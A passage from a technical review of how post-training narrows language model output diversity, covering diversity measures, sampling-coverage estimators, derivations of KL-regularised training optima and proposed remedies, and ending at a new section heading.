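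The bottleneck is an imperfect comparison for the same reason. Chance decides which alleles survive a bottleneck, whereas post-training pushes the model towards outputs that people or programs have scored highly. A closer parallel may be a selective sweep, in which a favoured allele spreads through a population and replaces the others. A sweep can cut heterozygosity sharply; in the worked example it falls by 77% rather than 5%. But a sweep still acts through individuals that carry alleles and reproduce, while post-training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so training on one set of questions can change the answers to others.

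Model outputs also have no fixed species. Biologists argue about where one species ends and another begins, but a bird's species stays the same from day to day. Whether two stories are the same kind depends on the researcher's sorting rule. Nucleotide diversity has a natural unit too, since anyone who compares two aligned DNA sequences will count the same number of differing letters, while the distance between two embeddings depends on the researcher's choice of embedding model.

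Extinction is also a weaker claim about a kind of answer than global extinction is about a species, because an answer lost to default collapse may return as soon as a user asks for it. A profile describes the model under only one prompt and one set of sampling settings, so showing a loss of steerability requires further measurements with prompts that request the missing kinds.

Conservationists usually have reason to regret the loss of a species, but a model's Hill number may fall only because post-training has removed errors, since wrong answers raise it as much as good ideas of the same frequency. Leinster's book develops a further family of measures that accounts for how valuable each species is, and Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing the Vendi score with a separate measure of quality.

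## Applying the measures to text, and tests of whether they work

Calculating a Hill number requires a list of frequencies, but a language model produces only texts. To get frequencies from texts, a researcher has to decide how to prompt the model, how many answers to draw and which answers to count as the same. Each decision can change the result, and researchers make them differently. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 188 papers that quantify diversity. It reports about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and that researchers rarely justify their choice of measure.

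### Sorting outputs into kinds

Exact matching works when answers are short. If a researcher asks a model to roll a 20-sided die, a program can extract the number and treat each of the 20 possible numbers as a separate kind. Exact matching is no use for whole paragraphs, because two paragraphs are almost never identical.

For longer texts, the measures that take the least compute are based on shared wording. Many use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. Self-BLEU averages the n-gram overlap between texts. A compression ratio divides the size of all the texts by their size after a program such as gzip has compressed them, so repetition raises it. With all of these measures, a paraphrase can count as diversity even when it adds no new idea.

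Embeddings handle paraphrases better but can put opposite claims close together. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory. Its embedding has a similarity of 0.94 to that of its negation, and about 0.8 to that of a sentence calling him the father of quantum theory.

Wright and colleagues therefore treat two claims as the same kind if each entails the other, which they test with a second model trained to recognise entailment. A judging model rated, on a five-point scale, how well the claims in each group belonged together. These groups scored 4.17, against 3.48 for groups made from embeddings. However, about 14% of the ungrouped claims they checked should have joined a group, against 0.4% with embeddings. Grouping by entailment tends to produce too many kinds, whereas clustering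 by embeddings tends to produce too few.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, group answers by usefulness instead. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same kind. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On 100 other pairs, the classifier matched the human labels 79% of the time (the paper's appendix gives 71%).

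Errors at this rate can inflate a model's score. The classifier compares each new answer with one member of every existing kind, and the answer starts a new kind if none match. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, independently each time, a model that gave the same answer ten times would score about two kinds on average. The lowest real score was 1.76, so the classifier probably makes fewer errors on near-identical answers, but small differences between models could still come from its errors.

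Every way of comparing outputs has its own blind spots, and a developer who trained a model to score well on one measure could exploit them:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What can raise the score without useful variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different short answers | Two wordings of one answer | Any change of wording |
| Shared n-grams, compression | Stock phrases and templates | Old ideas in new words | Synonyms, and often shorter answers |
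| Embedding distance | Differences of topic and general meaning | Negation, stance, small factual differences | Off-topic or incoherent answers |
| Mutual entailment | Separate and contradictory claims | Partial overlap between claims | Invented details |
| Trained classifier or judging model | Differences like those in its labels or instructions | Whatever these leave out | Changes that happen to fool the model |
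| Running programs on test inputs | Programs that compute different things | Different methods with the same result | Trivial changes to the returned value |
| Human raters | Differences of content | Patterns across large sets | Better writing, since raters confuse quality with diversity |

### Getting a base model to attempt the task

An assistant asked for a riddle will normally give one, but a base model may continue with a second request, a forum thread or a list of exercises, because all of these can follow such a request on the web. Counting these continuations as kinds of riddle makes the base model look more diverse than it is. Neither Wright and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues face this problem, because they test only post-trained models, but this also means they cannot measure what post-training removed.

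One remedy is to put a few example riddles in the prompt, although the base model may then imitate them and look less diverse than it is. Another is to supply the opening words of the answer, as Fortier and colleagues did with metaphors, but the choice of words can also narrow the range of answers.

A third option is to choose a task that already looks like an ordinary document. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* uses 108 open-ended programming tasks, each with a description of the input, an example and the first line of a function to complete. Even so, in a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, the base model had the highest embedding diversity but produced very few programs that ran. A base model's diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without the share of its outputs that attempted the task. Results are also more convincing if they hold under several prompts.

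### Temperature and length

Raising the temperature increases most diversity scores, but much of the increase is in wording. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) had a small language model write endings for a story about a man who sees a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1 the wording varied more, but one ending, "It turned out to be a mechanic," did not fit the story. A comparison at one temperature can therefore favour a model because that temperature suits it. Researchers can avoid this by testing each model at several temperatures and recording quality alongside diversity.

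Length can also distort the result. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news articles with summaries of them by six models. The journalists' articles had a higher compression ratio than GPT-4's summaries (2.62 against 2.36), which means they were more repetitive. But the articles were about eight times as long, and longer texts repeat more words. When the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article, the order reversed, with 2.27 for the articles and 2.29 for GPT-4.

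Cutting texts to the same length hides any repetition towards the end of long texts, and adding a new model with shorter outputs means recalculating every score. Length matters when measuring narrowing because assistants and base models often write answers of different lengths. Self-BLEU depended much less on length than distinct-word measures did, but that alone doesn't make it a better measure of diversity in ideas.

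### Kinds that a sample misses

Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, which is typical of studies in this field. A kind of answer with probability 0.04 has about a 52% chance (0.96¹⁶) of not appearing in 16 samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs 74 samples, or 299 if its probability is 0.01.

Taking too few samples misses a larger share of a diverse model's kinds of answer than of a narrow one's, so it makes narrowing look smaller. Suppose a base model has 100 equally common kinds of answer and its post-trained version has 10. In 16 samples, the researcher will see about 15 kinds from the base model and 8 from the post-trained one, so a tenfold loss will look less than twofold.

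Expected heterozygosity is safer because the share of sampled pairs that differ is correct on average at any sample size, but it can still be imprecise. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and only about one of those pairs will match for the base model in this example. An effective number calculated from that one match could be far off.

Ecologists have the same problem with rare species and use the rarest ones they did find to estimate how much they missed. Let f₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of n outputs, and f₂ the number that appear exactly twice. Many kinds that appear only once suggest that more remain unseen. Coverage is the share of the model's total probability that belongs to kinds already in the sample. Wright and colleagues estimate it with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao and Lou Jost:

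C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Suppose 16 answers fall into eight kinds, which appear 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four kinds appear once (f₁ = 4) and two appear twice (f₂ = 2), which gives an estimated coverage of 0.77. So there is about a 23% chance that the next answer will be of a new kind.

The Chao1 estimator, also by Chao, uses the same two counts to estimate the total number of kinds, including unseen ones. In its simplest form it adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, which here gives 8 + 16/4 = 12. Statisticians treat this as an estimate of the minimum total, because a sample contains little information about extremely rare kinds. For a language model the true total may have no useful meaning, since almost any string has some tiny probability.

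Both estimates are sensitive to sorting errors. Suppose the classifier counts two paraphrases of the most common answer as two new kinds. The observed number of kinds rises from 8 to 10, but Chao1 rises from 12 to 19 and estimated coverage falls to 0.64. This is less of a problem in bird surveys, because observers seldom mistake a familiar bird for a new species.

Rarefaction makes samples comparable by randomly discarding outputs from the larger ones. Wright and colleagues reduce the samples to the same coverage, so that each represents an equal share of its model's behaviour. They argue that reducing them to the same size is unfair to the more diverse model, because a hundred claims may include nearly everything that a narrow model produces but only a small part of what a varied one does.

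### Measuring the diversity of claims

Wright and colleagues applied these methods to 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families. They chose 155 topics, from democracy to the Berlin Wall, and asked about each in 200 ways. Each system answered each question once from memory and once with web pages in its prompt. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that entailed each other. They then reduced the samples to equal coverage and calculated the Hill number of order 1, which they call Hill–Shannon diversity.

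Newer models produced more diverse claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average, about 2,600 effective claims per topic, more than five times GPT-4o's. The top 40 results of a Google search had about 3,100. Adding web pages to the prompt raised a system's score by about 660 on average. Small models scored higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored lower.

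When the researchers measured the same answers by average embedding similarity, the differences by size and from adding web pages disappeared. Entailment evidently captures something that embeddings miss. The Shannon examples are a good reason to prefer entailment for factual claims, though this discrepancy alone doesn't prove that it is more accurate.

The rising trend seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that individual models had become more repetitive on most measures, but both results may be right because the studies measure different things. Wright and colleagues pool answers to 200 differently worded requests, so a model could give nearly the same answer every time it gets a particular request and still score well. They also don't check whether the claims are true, so invented details count towards the score. They had no base models, so the trend shows how products have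 changed and could come from pretraining as easily as from post-training.

### Checking the scores against people

Tevet and Berant devised a direct test of whether a measure detects differences of content. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content, then to pick one response and rephrase it five times. The first set has high content diversity and the second has low, although the wording varies in both. A good measure should tell them apart. The table gives the share of sets that each measure classified correctly at its best threshold, where guessing would achieve 50%:

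| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Human ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

The ranking changed in a second test, which used model outputs sampled at different temperatures. On replies to comments, distinct-n correlated with temperature at 0.89, while human ratings correlated with temperature at 0.81. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. The embedding models are now old, so their gap from human ratings may have changed, but distinct-n's weakness remains because it counts n-grams.

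Human ratings of diversity are an imperfect standard. In pilot studies, raters gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets of responses, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality separately first. Raters also had trouble with sets of more than ten responses, so they can't directly judge the large samples needed to find rare kinds of response. A model used as a judge can read larger sets. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that one model's diversity ratings matched those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time on a task that asks for everyday sentences. This result is encouraging for short texts, but model ratings of stories and essays need to be tested separately.

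Other researchers check whether different scores correlate. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that compression ratio correlated strongly with most n-gram measures, so reporting all of them adds little. It recommends compression ratios for the words and their parts of speech, along with Self-BLEU and a count of long repeated phrases. The part-of-speech ratio, computed after replacing each word with its grammatical category, separated human from model summaries most often. A pairwise score based on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings, barely varied between sources.

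Agreement between the scores doesn't validate them, because they could all miss the same thing. These measures all count surface repetition, and the researchers collected no human judgments. Gzip also finds repeats only within the last 32 kilobytes, so the compression ratio doesn't reflect a phrase repeated in two summaries that are farther apart than that in the combined file.

Wording can become more varied while meaning narrows, as Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3. A study that measures only the variety of wording may therefore miss a loss of ideas.

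### Diversity among acceptable outputs

A model can score well on almost any diversity measure by producing nonsense. Zhang and colleagues address this by scoring how useful a series of answers is to a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but an answer scores zero if the user has already seen one of the same kind. Later answers count for less because the user may have stopped. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores only 2.2 out of 10.

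The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 from each of 20 post-trained models, using 100 prompts of their own and 1,000 from ChatGPT users. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave 6.7 different kinds of answer on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a score that combined variety with quality, GPT-4o overtook Llama 3.2 1B, by 3.3 to 2.8, and Gemma 2 2B, another small model, scored highest at 4.6.

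Eight of the authors also answered the 100 prompts, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most models. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models they tested roughly matched the human group's variety. Telling a model to be original increased variety only a little. On these prompts, the models could give other answers but rarely did so by default. Zhang and colleagues note that users may not always want variety, and a model that always recommends the same car may be doing what they want.

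*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* compares base, SFT and preference-tuned models. For its programming tasks, an output is valid if it runs without error and returns a value on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same kind if they return the same values on those inputs. The main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of kinds of valid program divided by the number of samples.

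Preference-tuned models were more diverse than both SFT and base models by effective semantic diversity, although they were often less diverse by ordinary measures. They scored higher because they produced many more valid programs, even though those programs varied less. Suppose that 20 of a base model's 100 programs run and all 20 differ, while 90 of a preference-tuned model's 100 programs run but fall into only 40 kinds. The preference-tuned model's valid programs are more repetitive, but a user who draws 100 samples gets twice as many different ones.

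This supports both sides of the dispute over error removal. Much of the base model's apparent variety consisted of failures, but preference tuning also made the successful outputs less varied. Which effect matters more depends on whether the user can discard bad outputs.

The paper's alternative score, which compares pairs of programs, can be higher for a model that writes broken code, because it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5, while a model that always writes the working program would score 0. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of each. But GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity, and a judging model may favour the polished style that preference tuning produces. The evidence from programs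 is stronger because it doesn't depend on a judging model.

### Patterns that general scores overlook

A measure can work well on average and still miss a pattern that readers notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines two such patterns in stories, the emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and the type of opening. Both became less varied even when the researchers used post-training methods designed to preserve diversity. They tentatively suggest that the preference data contain an implicit bias towards certain arcs and openings, which training amplifies.

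A claim that a training method has prevented narrowing may hold only for the measure used. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, for example, reports that its method closed about 85% of the gap in semantic diversity between a base model and its post-trained version on stories. That is a large improvement in semantic diversity, but the stories might still share an emotional arc. Researchers can check for such similarities by testing for patterns that weren't used to design the method.

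A stricter test is whether a measure predicts something other than diversity. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, try this with differences between models. Their starting point is normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

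Two texts with much in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. But the distance also depends on which characters each text uses and how often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffle the bytes of every text, measure the distances again and subtract the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances predict. The remainder reflects the order of the characters. They call it inferred generative-process diversity because they theorise that it reflects differences in how the models produce text.

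They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested whether the distance between two models predicted how often both gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant models shared modestly fewer wrong answers. With ability and embedding distance held fixed, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Pairs in the most distant group shared about half as much excess error as pairs in the closest group. Embedding distance alone, with ability held fixed, predicted almost nothing.

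Without the correction for character frequencies, compression distance had a correlation of +0.10 with shared failure, meaning that models measured as more distant failed together slightly more often. Off-the-shelf compression scores may therefore be misleading as measures of diversity.

Tieman and Markou also calculated the raw distance between repeated answers from the same model, which is closer to what studies of narrowing need. Across the 38 models, it correlated at 0.85 with embedding distance, so the two measures mostly agreed about which models vary more. They did not test whether this variation within a model predicts its failures, or compare base models with their post-trained versions.

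## What the mathematics of post-training predicts

Every post-training method adjusts a model to improve some score, and one distribution over answers, or sometimes more than one, achieves the best possible score. That distribution shows how the method would change a model's diversity if training went perfectly. It also gives a baseline for the dispute over error removal, because we can work out from it whether perfect training would narrow the range of good answers or only remove bad ones.

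### Supervised fine-tuning copies its examples

SFT minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(y) over the example answers, where p(y) is the model's probability for answer y. If q(y) is the share of examples that give answer y, then

−Σ q(y) ln p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the examples, which training can't change. KL(q‖p) is the KL divergence, Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)). It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model produces each output exactly as often as it appears in the examples.

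If 80% of the metaphors for time in the SFT examples are rivers and 20% are thieves, a model that uses the same proportions has a cross-entropy of 0.50. An even split gives 0.69 and a 95–5 split gives 0.64, so SFT penalises a model for being either more or less varied than its examples. But the formula contains no term for the base model. If the base model also produced ten other metaphors and the examples include none of them, the loss is lowest when their probability is zero.

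How far SFT narrows a model therefore depends on the examples. Each prompt usually has only one example, but a model generalises across similar prompts, so variety in the whole collection matters too. A model trained on examples from a few labellers or from another model picks up their habits. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models' samples more diverse, notes that training on one solution per problem misses many valid ones, and that more solutions don't help if training still merges them into one dominant approach. The formula doesn't predict such merging, so it would have to come from how the model learns.

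### The optimum of reward maximisation

In reinforcement learning, each answer y receives a reward R(y). Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and maximise

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β KL(p‖p_base)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model p_base is the model at the start of this stage. In RLHF, p_base is usually the SFT model, so it has already lost any diversity that SFT removed.

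Both Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum in a few lines. Define a new distribution

p*(y) = p_base(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives ln p_base(y) = ln p*(y) − R(y)/β + ln Z. Substituting this into J(p) cancels the reward term and leaves

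J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*)

Z doesn't depend on p, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which means p = p*. DPO has the same optimum, with a reward inferred from the ranked pairs.

Z also cancels when we compare two answers:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = [p_base(y₁)/p_base(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. Because the gap is in the exponent, small changes in β have very large effects:

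| β | Odds multiplier for a reward gap of 0.1 | Odds multiplier for a reward gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | more than 10²¹⁷ |

Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common. Values from different studies aren't directly comparable, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The effect of a given β also depends on the starting model. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, Dymetman calculates that a model will be right 90% of the time at a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and at about 0.45 if the base model is right half the time.

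### What the optimum preserves

The exponential is always positive, so every answer with nonzero probability in the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. In the terms used for diversity profiles, the optimum reweights answers but deletes none.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same property and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true only in the sense that any kind of answer that started with a probability above zero stays above zero, though it may become too rare to observe. If two kinds of answer start out equally common and one has a reward 0.5 lower, then at β = 0.1 the worse kind keeps a probability of about 1 in 149 and has about a 10% chance of appearing in 16 samples. At β = 0.001, it would be too rare to ever appear in practice.

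The optimum also preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 36% of the time and by method B 4% of the time, and is wrong the other 60%. A program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model is right more than 99.9% of the time, but A is still nine times as common as B. Expected heterozygosity among the correct answers is 0.18 both before and after training.

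With right-or-wrong rewards, perfect training would only remove errors. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. It is the closest distribution to the base model among those that are always right. This formula alone can't explain why a model would narrow among its correct answers, as Karouzos and colleagues found on some tasks.

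That result depends on the penalty. Without it, a model that always gives one correct answer scores the same as the filtered model. Even with the penalty, narrowing lowers the score only modestly. Keeping only a share A of the base model's distribution incurs a penalty of −β ln A, so at β = 0.1 a model that discards 99% of its former behaviour loses 0.46 in reward.

### How concentrated the target is

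GX-Chen and colleagues argue that in two common settings the optimum itself lacks diversity, so better optimisation would not help. When the penalty is weak and rewards vary, the answer with the highest reward takes nearly all the probability. A correct but rare method also stays rare, however weak the penalty is, if rewards are equal and starting probabilities are very unequal.

They count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, the model that stays at 9 to 1 isn't diverse, although it has lost none of the variety among its correct answers. Their argument about equal rewards therefore explains why reinforcement learning doesn't add variety, and only their argument about unequal rewards explains a loss.

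The usual remedy for concentration is to reverse the penalty. KL(p‖p_base), the reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers and costs little when the model drops something the base model used to produce. KL(p_base‖p), the forward KL, averages over the base model's answers and becomes infinite if the new model gives any of them zero probability. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast applies when a model is too simple to match its target. With a flexible enough model, what matters is the target, and with a forward-KL penalty the target is

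p(y) = β p_base(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards still keep their base odds, and a small β still concentrates probability on the highest rewards.

The formula also implies that the forward penalty concentrates probability much less than the reverse one, which their summary underplays. If two kinds are again equally common, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the worse kind keeps 9% of the probability under the forward penalty and 0.7% under the reverse. At β = 0.001 it keeps about 0.1% under the forward penalty and less than one part in 10²¹⁷ under the reverse. Both penalties can reduce a model's diversity, but under the forward penalty a user might still see the worse kind.

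GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards. Two answers end up equally probable if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. For the two methods that the reference model favours 9 to 1, with β = 0.1, the difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) takes the most probable good answer in each batch as an anchor and gives every other good answer the bonus needed to make it as probable as the anchor.

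They tested it by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned to produce the two numbers about equally often.

The results were less clear on open-ended requests from chat users. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer in ten samples. Ordinary training left this at 3.9 to 4.0. MARA raised it to 4.1 with the reverse penalty and 4.6 with the forward one, though the standard errors were about 0.25. Diversity measured by embeddings fell in every trained model, including the two trained with MARA.

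MARA equalises the probabilities of individual answers, but not of kinds of answer. If method A has nine times as many good wordings as method B, and every wording has the same probability, method A is still nine times as likely as method B.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human raters don't give equal rewards to equally good answers if they have a taste for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and treat it as a basic cause of mode collapse that lies in the data. Suppose the reward is the answer's true quality Q(y) plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

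R(y) = Q(y) + α ln p_base(y)

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p_base(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(Q(y)/β)

With this bias, training raises the base odds between equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β instead of leaving them fixed. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. This has the same form as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, but applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. Because α is divided by β, even a weak bias can have a large effect when β is small.

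The paper reports that the bias appears in preference datasets and links it to established findings in cognitive psychology. A test for this bias has to separate familiarity from quality, because the two often go together. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that improbable text is often defective and that quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range, so a rater who prefers the more probable of two answers may be choosing the better one.

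Developers also use language models as raters, and these seem to have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, in which models that appeared to favour their own writing were favouring text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its bias towards predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This makes a runaway loop less likely, since a model whose output has narrowed is not a much more biased rater.

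In their summary of the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that raters' bias toward familiar text would cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. The formula supports this claim if a "perfect" reward model is one that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, including that bias. The argument doesn't extend to RLVR, where a program checks the answer without favouring familiar text.

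Sharpening of this kind fits the view that post-training brings out what the base model already preferred, but because it acts on whole texts, it can change which kind of answer is most common. Suppose the base model gives answers of kind A 90% of the time, spread over 100 equally likely wordings, and kind B 10% of the time, always in the same words. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises B to about 55%. A stock phrase can therefore become the usual answer even if the base model usually expressed a different idea. This effect can't explain why text-davinci-002 favoured 97, since each random integer has essentially one wording.

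### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the remedy that gave the paper its title, requires no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than one joke, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reasoning is that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but the most typical list of five contains different jokes, so sharpening the distribution over whole answers leaves the variety within the list intact.

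The stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers in one list, on questions with many valid answers. When the models could give up to 50 answers, the plain request covered 89% of the valid ones with Llama 8B and 90% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 79% and 69%. Some of that gap came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, since a plain request in the system prompt covered 72% and 68%.

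Results from either prompt show that the model can still give the missing answers, as expected, since the optimum doesn't delete any answers. But they can't show that typicality bias made those answers rare, because any process that concentrates a model's default answers without affecting its response to explicit requests would produce the same result.

### When training falls short of the optimum

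Real training stops early, uses a limited number of samples and adjusts parameters that all prompts share. One prediction holds regardless, because a standard language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The other predictions about reinforcement learning (how much probability a worse answer keeps, the constant 9 to 1, the rise to 81 to 1) depend on training getting close to the optimum.

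In GX-Chen and colleagues' test, the numbers 1 and 2 had the same reward, so the optimum would keep the base model's odds. Most of the runs that collapsed ended up giving 1, which the base model favoured, nearly 100% of the time. Unless the base model already favoured 1 that strongly, the training process itself must have made the outputs more concentrated than the optimum would.

Abhijeet Sinha, Sundari Elango and Dianbo Liu describe a process that could do this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a model with one adjustable number per outcome, trained to maximise average reward with no penalty. If a(i) is the reward of outcome i minus the current average reward, the log odds between two outcomes change at the rate

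d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ a(i) − pⱼ a(j)

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability. When two outcomes are equally good, the more common one therefore gains probability faster, and the larger lead speeds up its gains further.

In the earlier example, method A has 36%, method B has 4% and wrong answers have 60%. A and B are equally far above the average, but the push on A is nine times as large. Under the equation, the odds of A over B start at 9 to 1, rise to about 30 to 1 by the time the error rate is down to 10%, and reach nearly 100 to 1 when it is 1%. At the optimum with a penalty, the odds would still be 9 to 1.

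If every remaining outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the odds stop changing, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable. The paper's abstract also says that the log odds change in proportion to the difference in reward. That would keep the odds between equally rewarded outcomes fixed, which contradicts the theorem. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the odds back towards the reference model, although a weak penalty may do so too slowly to matter.

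The drift weakens as the model makes fewer errors. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a group in which every answer is right gives no learning signal. At a 1% error rate, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no errors. By then, however, the odds have already shifted, and the reward does nothing to restore them.

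The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the multiplier, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards, so a reward of 1 against 0.5 leads to odds of 2 to 1. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known, finite set of valid solutions, and measured how many of these the trained model found:

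| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures from a top view | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, and both methods included a KL penalty. The comparison leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how much of that model's variety GRPO removed. The method also requires a program that classifies answers by outcome. On the causal task, the method's score ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and on a limit that prevents extreme rewards.

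Dymetman points out that a model may also be unable to represent the optimum. A model can always memorise one correct answer, but keeping all the correct answers in their original proportions requires the right probabilities at every branching point. He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The model's input is only the previous token, so it can't use the first token when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on three of the nine correct sequences, the ones that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on one sequence.

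Dymetman then gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so it could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed to a single answer when β was small, because the push towards correctness was strong early in training. Training with a larger β before reducing it made the collapse much less severe, so the result depends on the order of training as well as the final objective.

### Changing the divergence

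In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity collapse in RLVR. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while those trained with forward KL produced several. Models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

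Li and colleagues changed more than the direction of the divergence, so their result does not necessarily contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who hold that the direction does not decide diversity. Before training, Li and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model and separated the problems it nearly always solved from the rest. On the harder problems they used the reward with no divergence penalty. On the easy ones they applied only the penalty, using saved correct answers from the starting model.

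With forward KL, the second part amounts to SFT on the model's own earlier answers, which Li and colleagues call rehearsal. This part has no reward term, so GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the forward-KL target does not apply, and the ideal result on those problems is the starting model's own distribution of correct answers. The method beat GRPO on single attempts and on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. That is good evidence that rehearsal preserves variety, but weaker evidence that reversing the penalty in an otherwise standard objective would do the same.

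Dymetman also favours forward KL, with the filtered model as the target, because it penalises a model for dropping any correct answer. But forward KL can leave accuracy low when the model can't represent the target. In his small example, the version that best covered the correct sequences was right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35%, while the collapsed version was almost always right.

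## Measurements on released base and post-trained checkpoints

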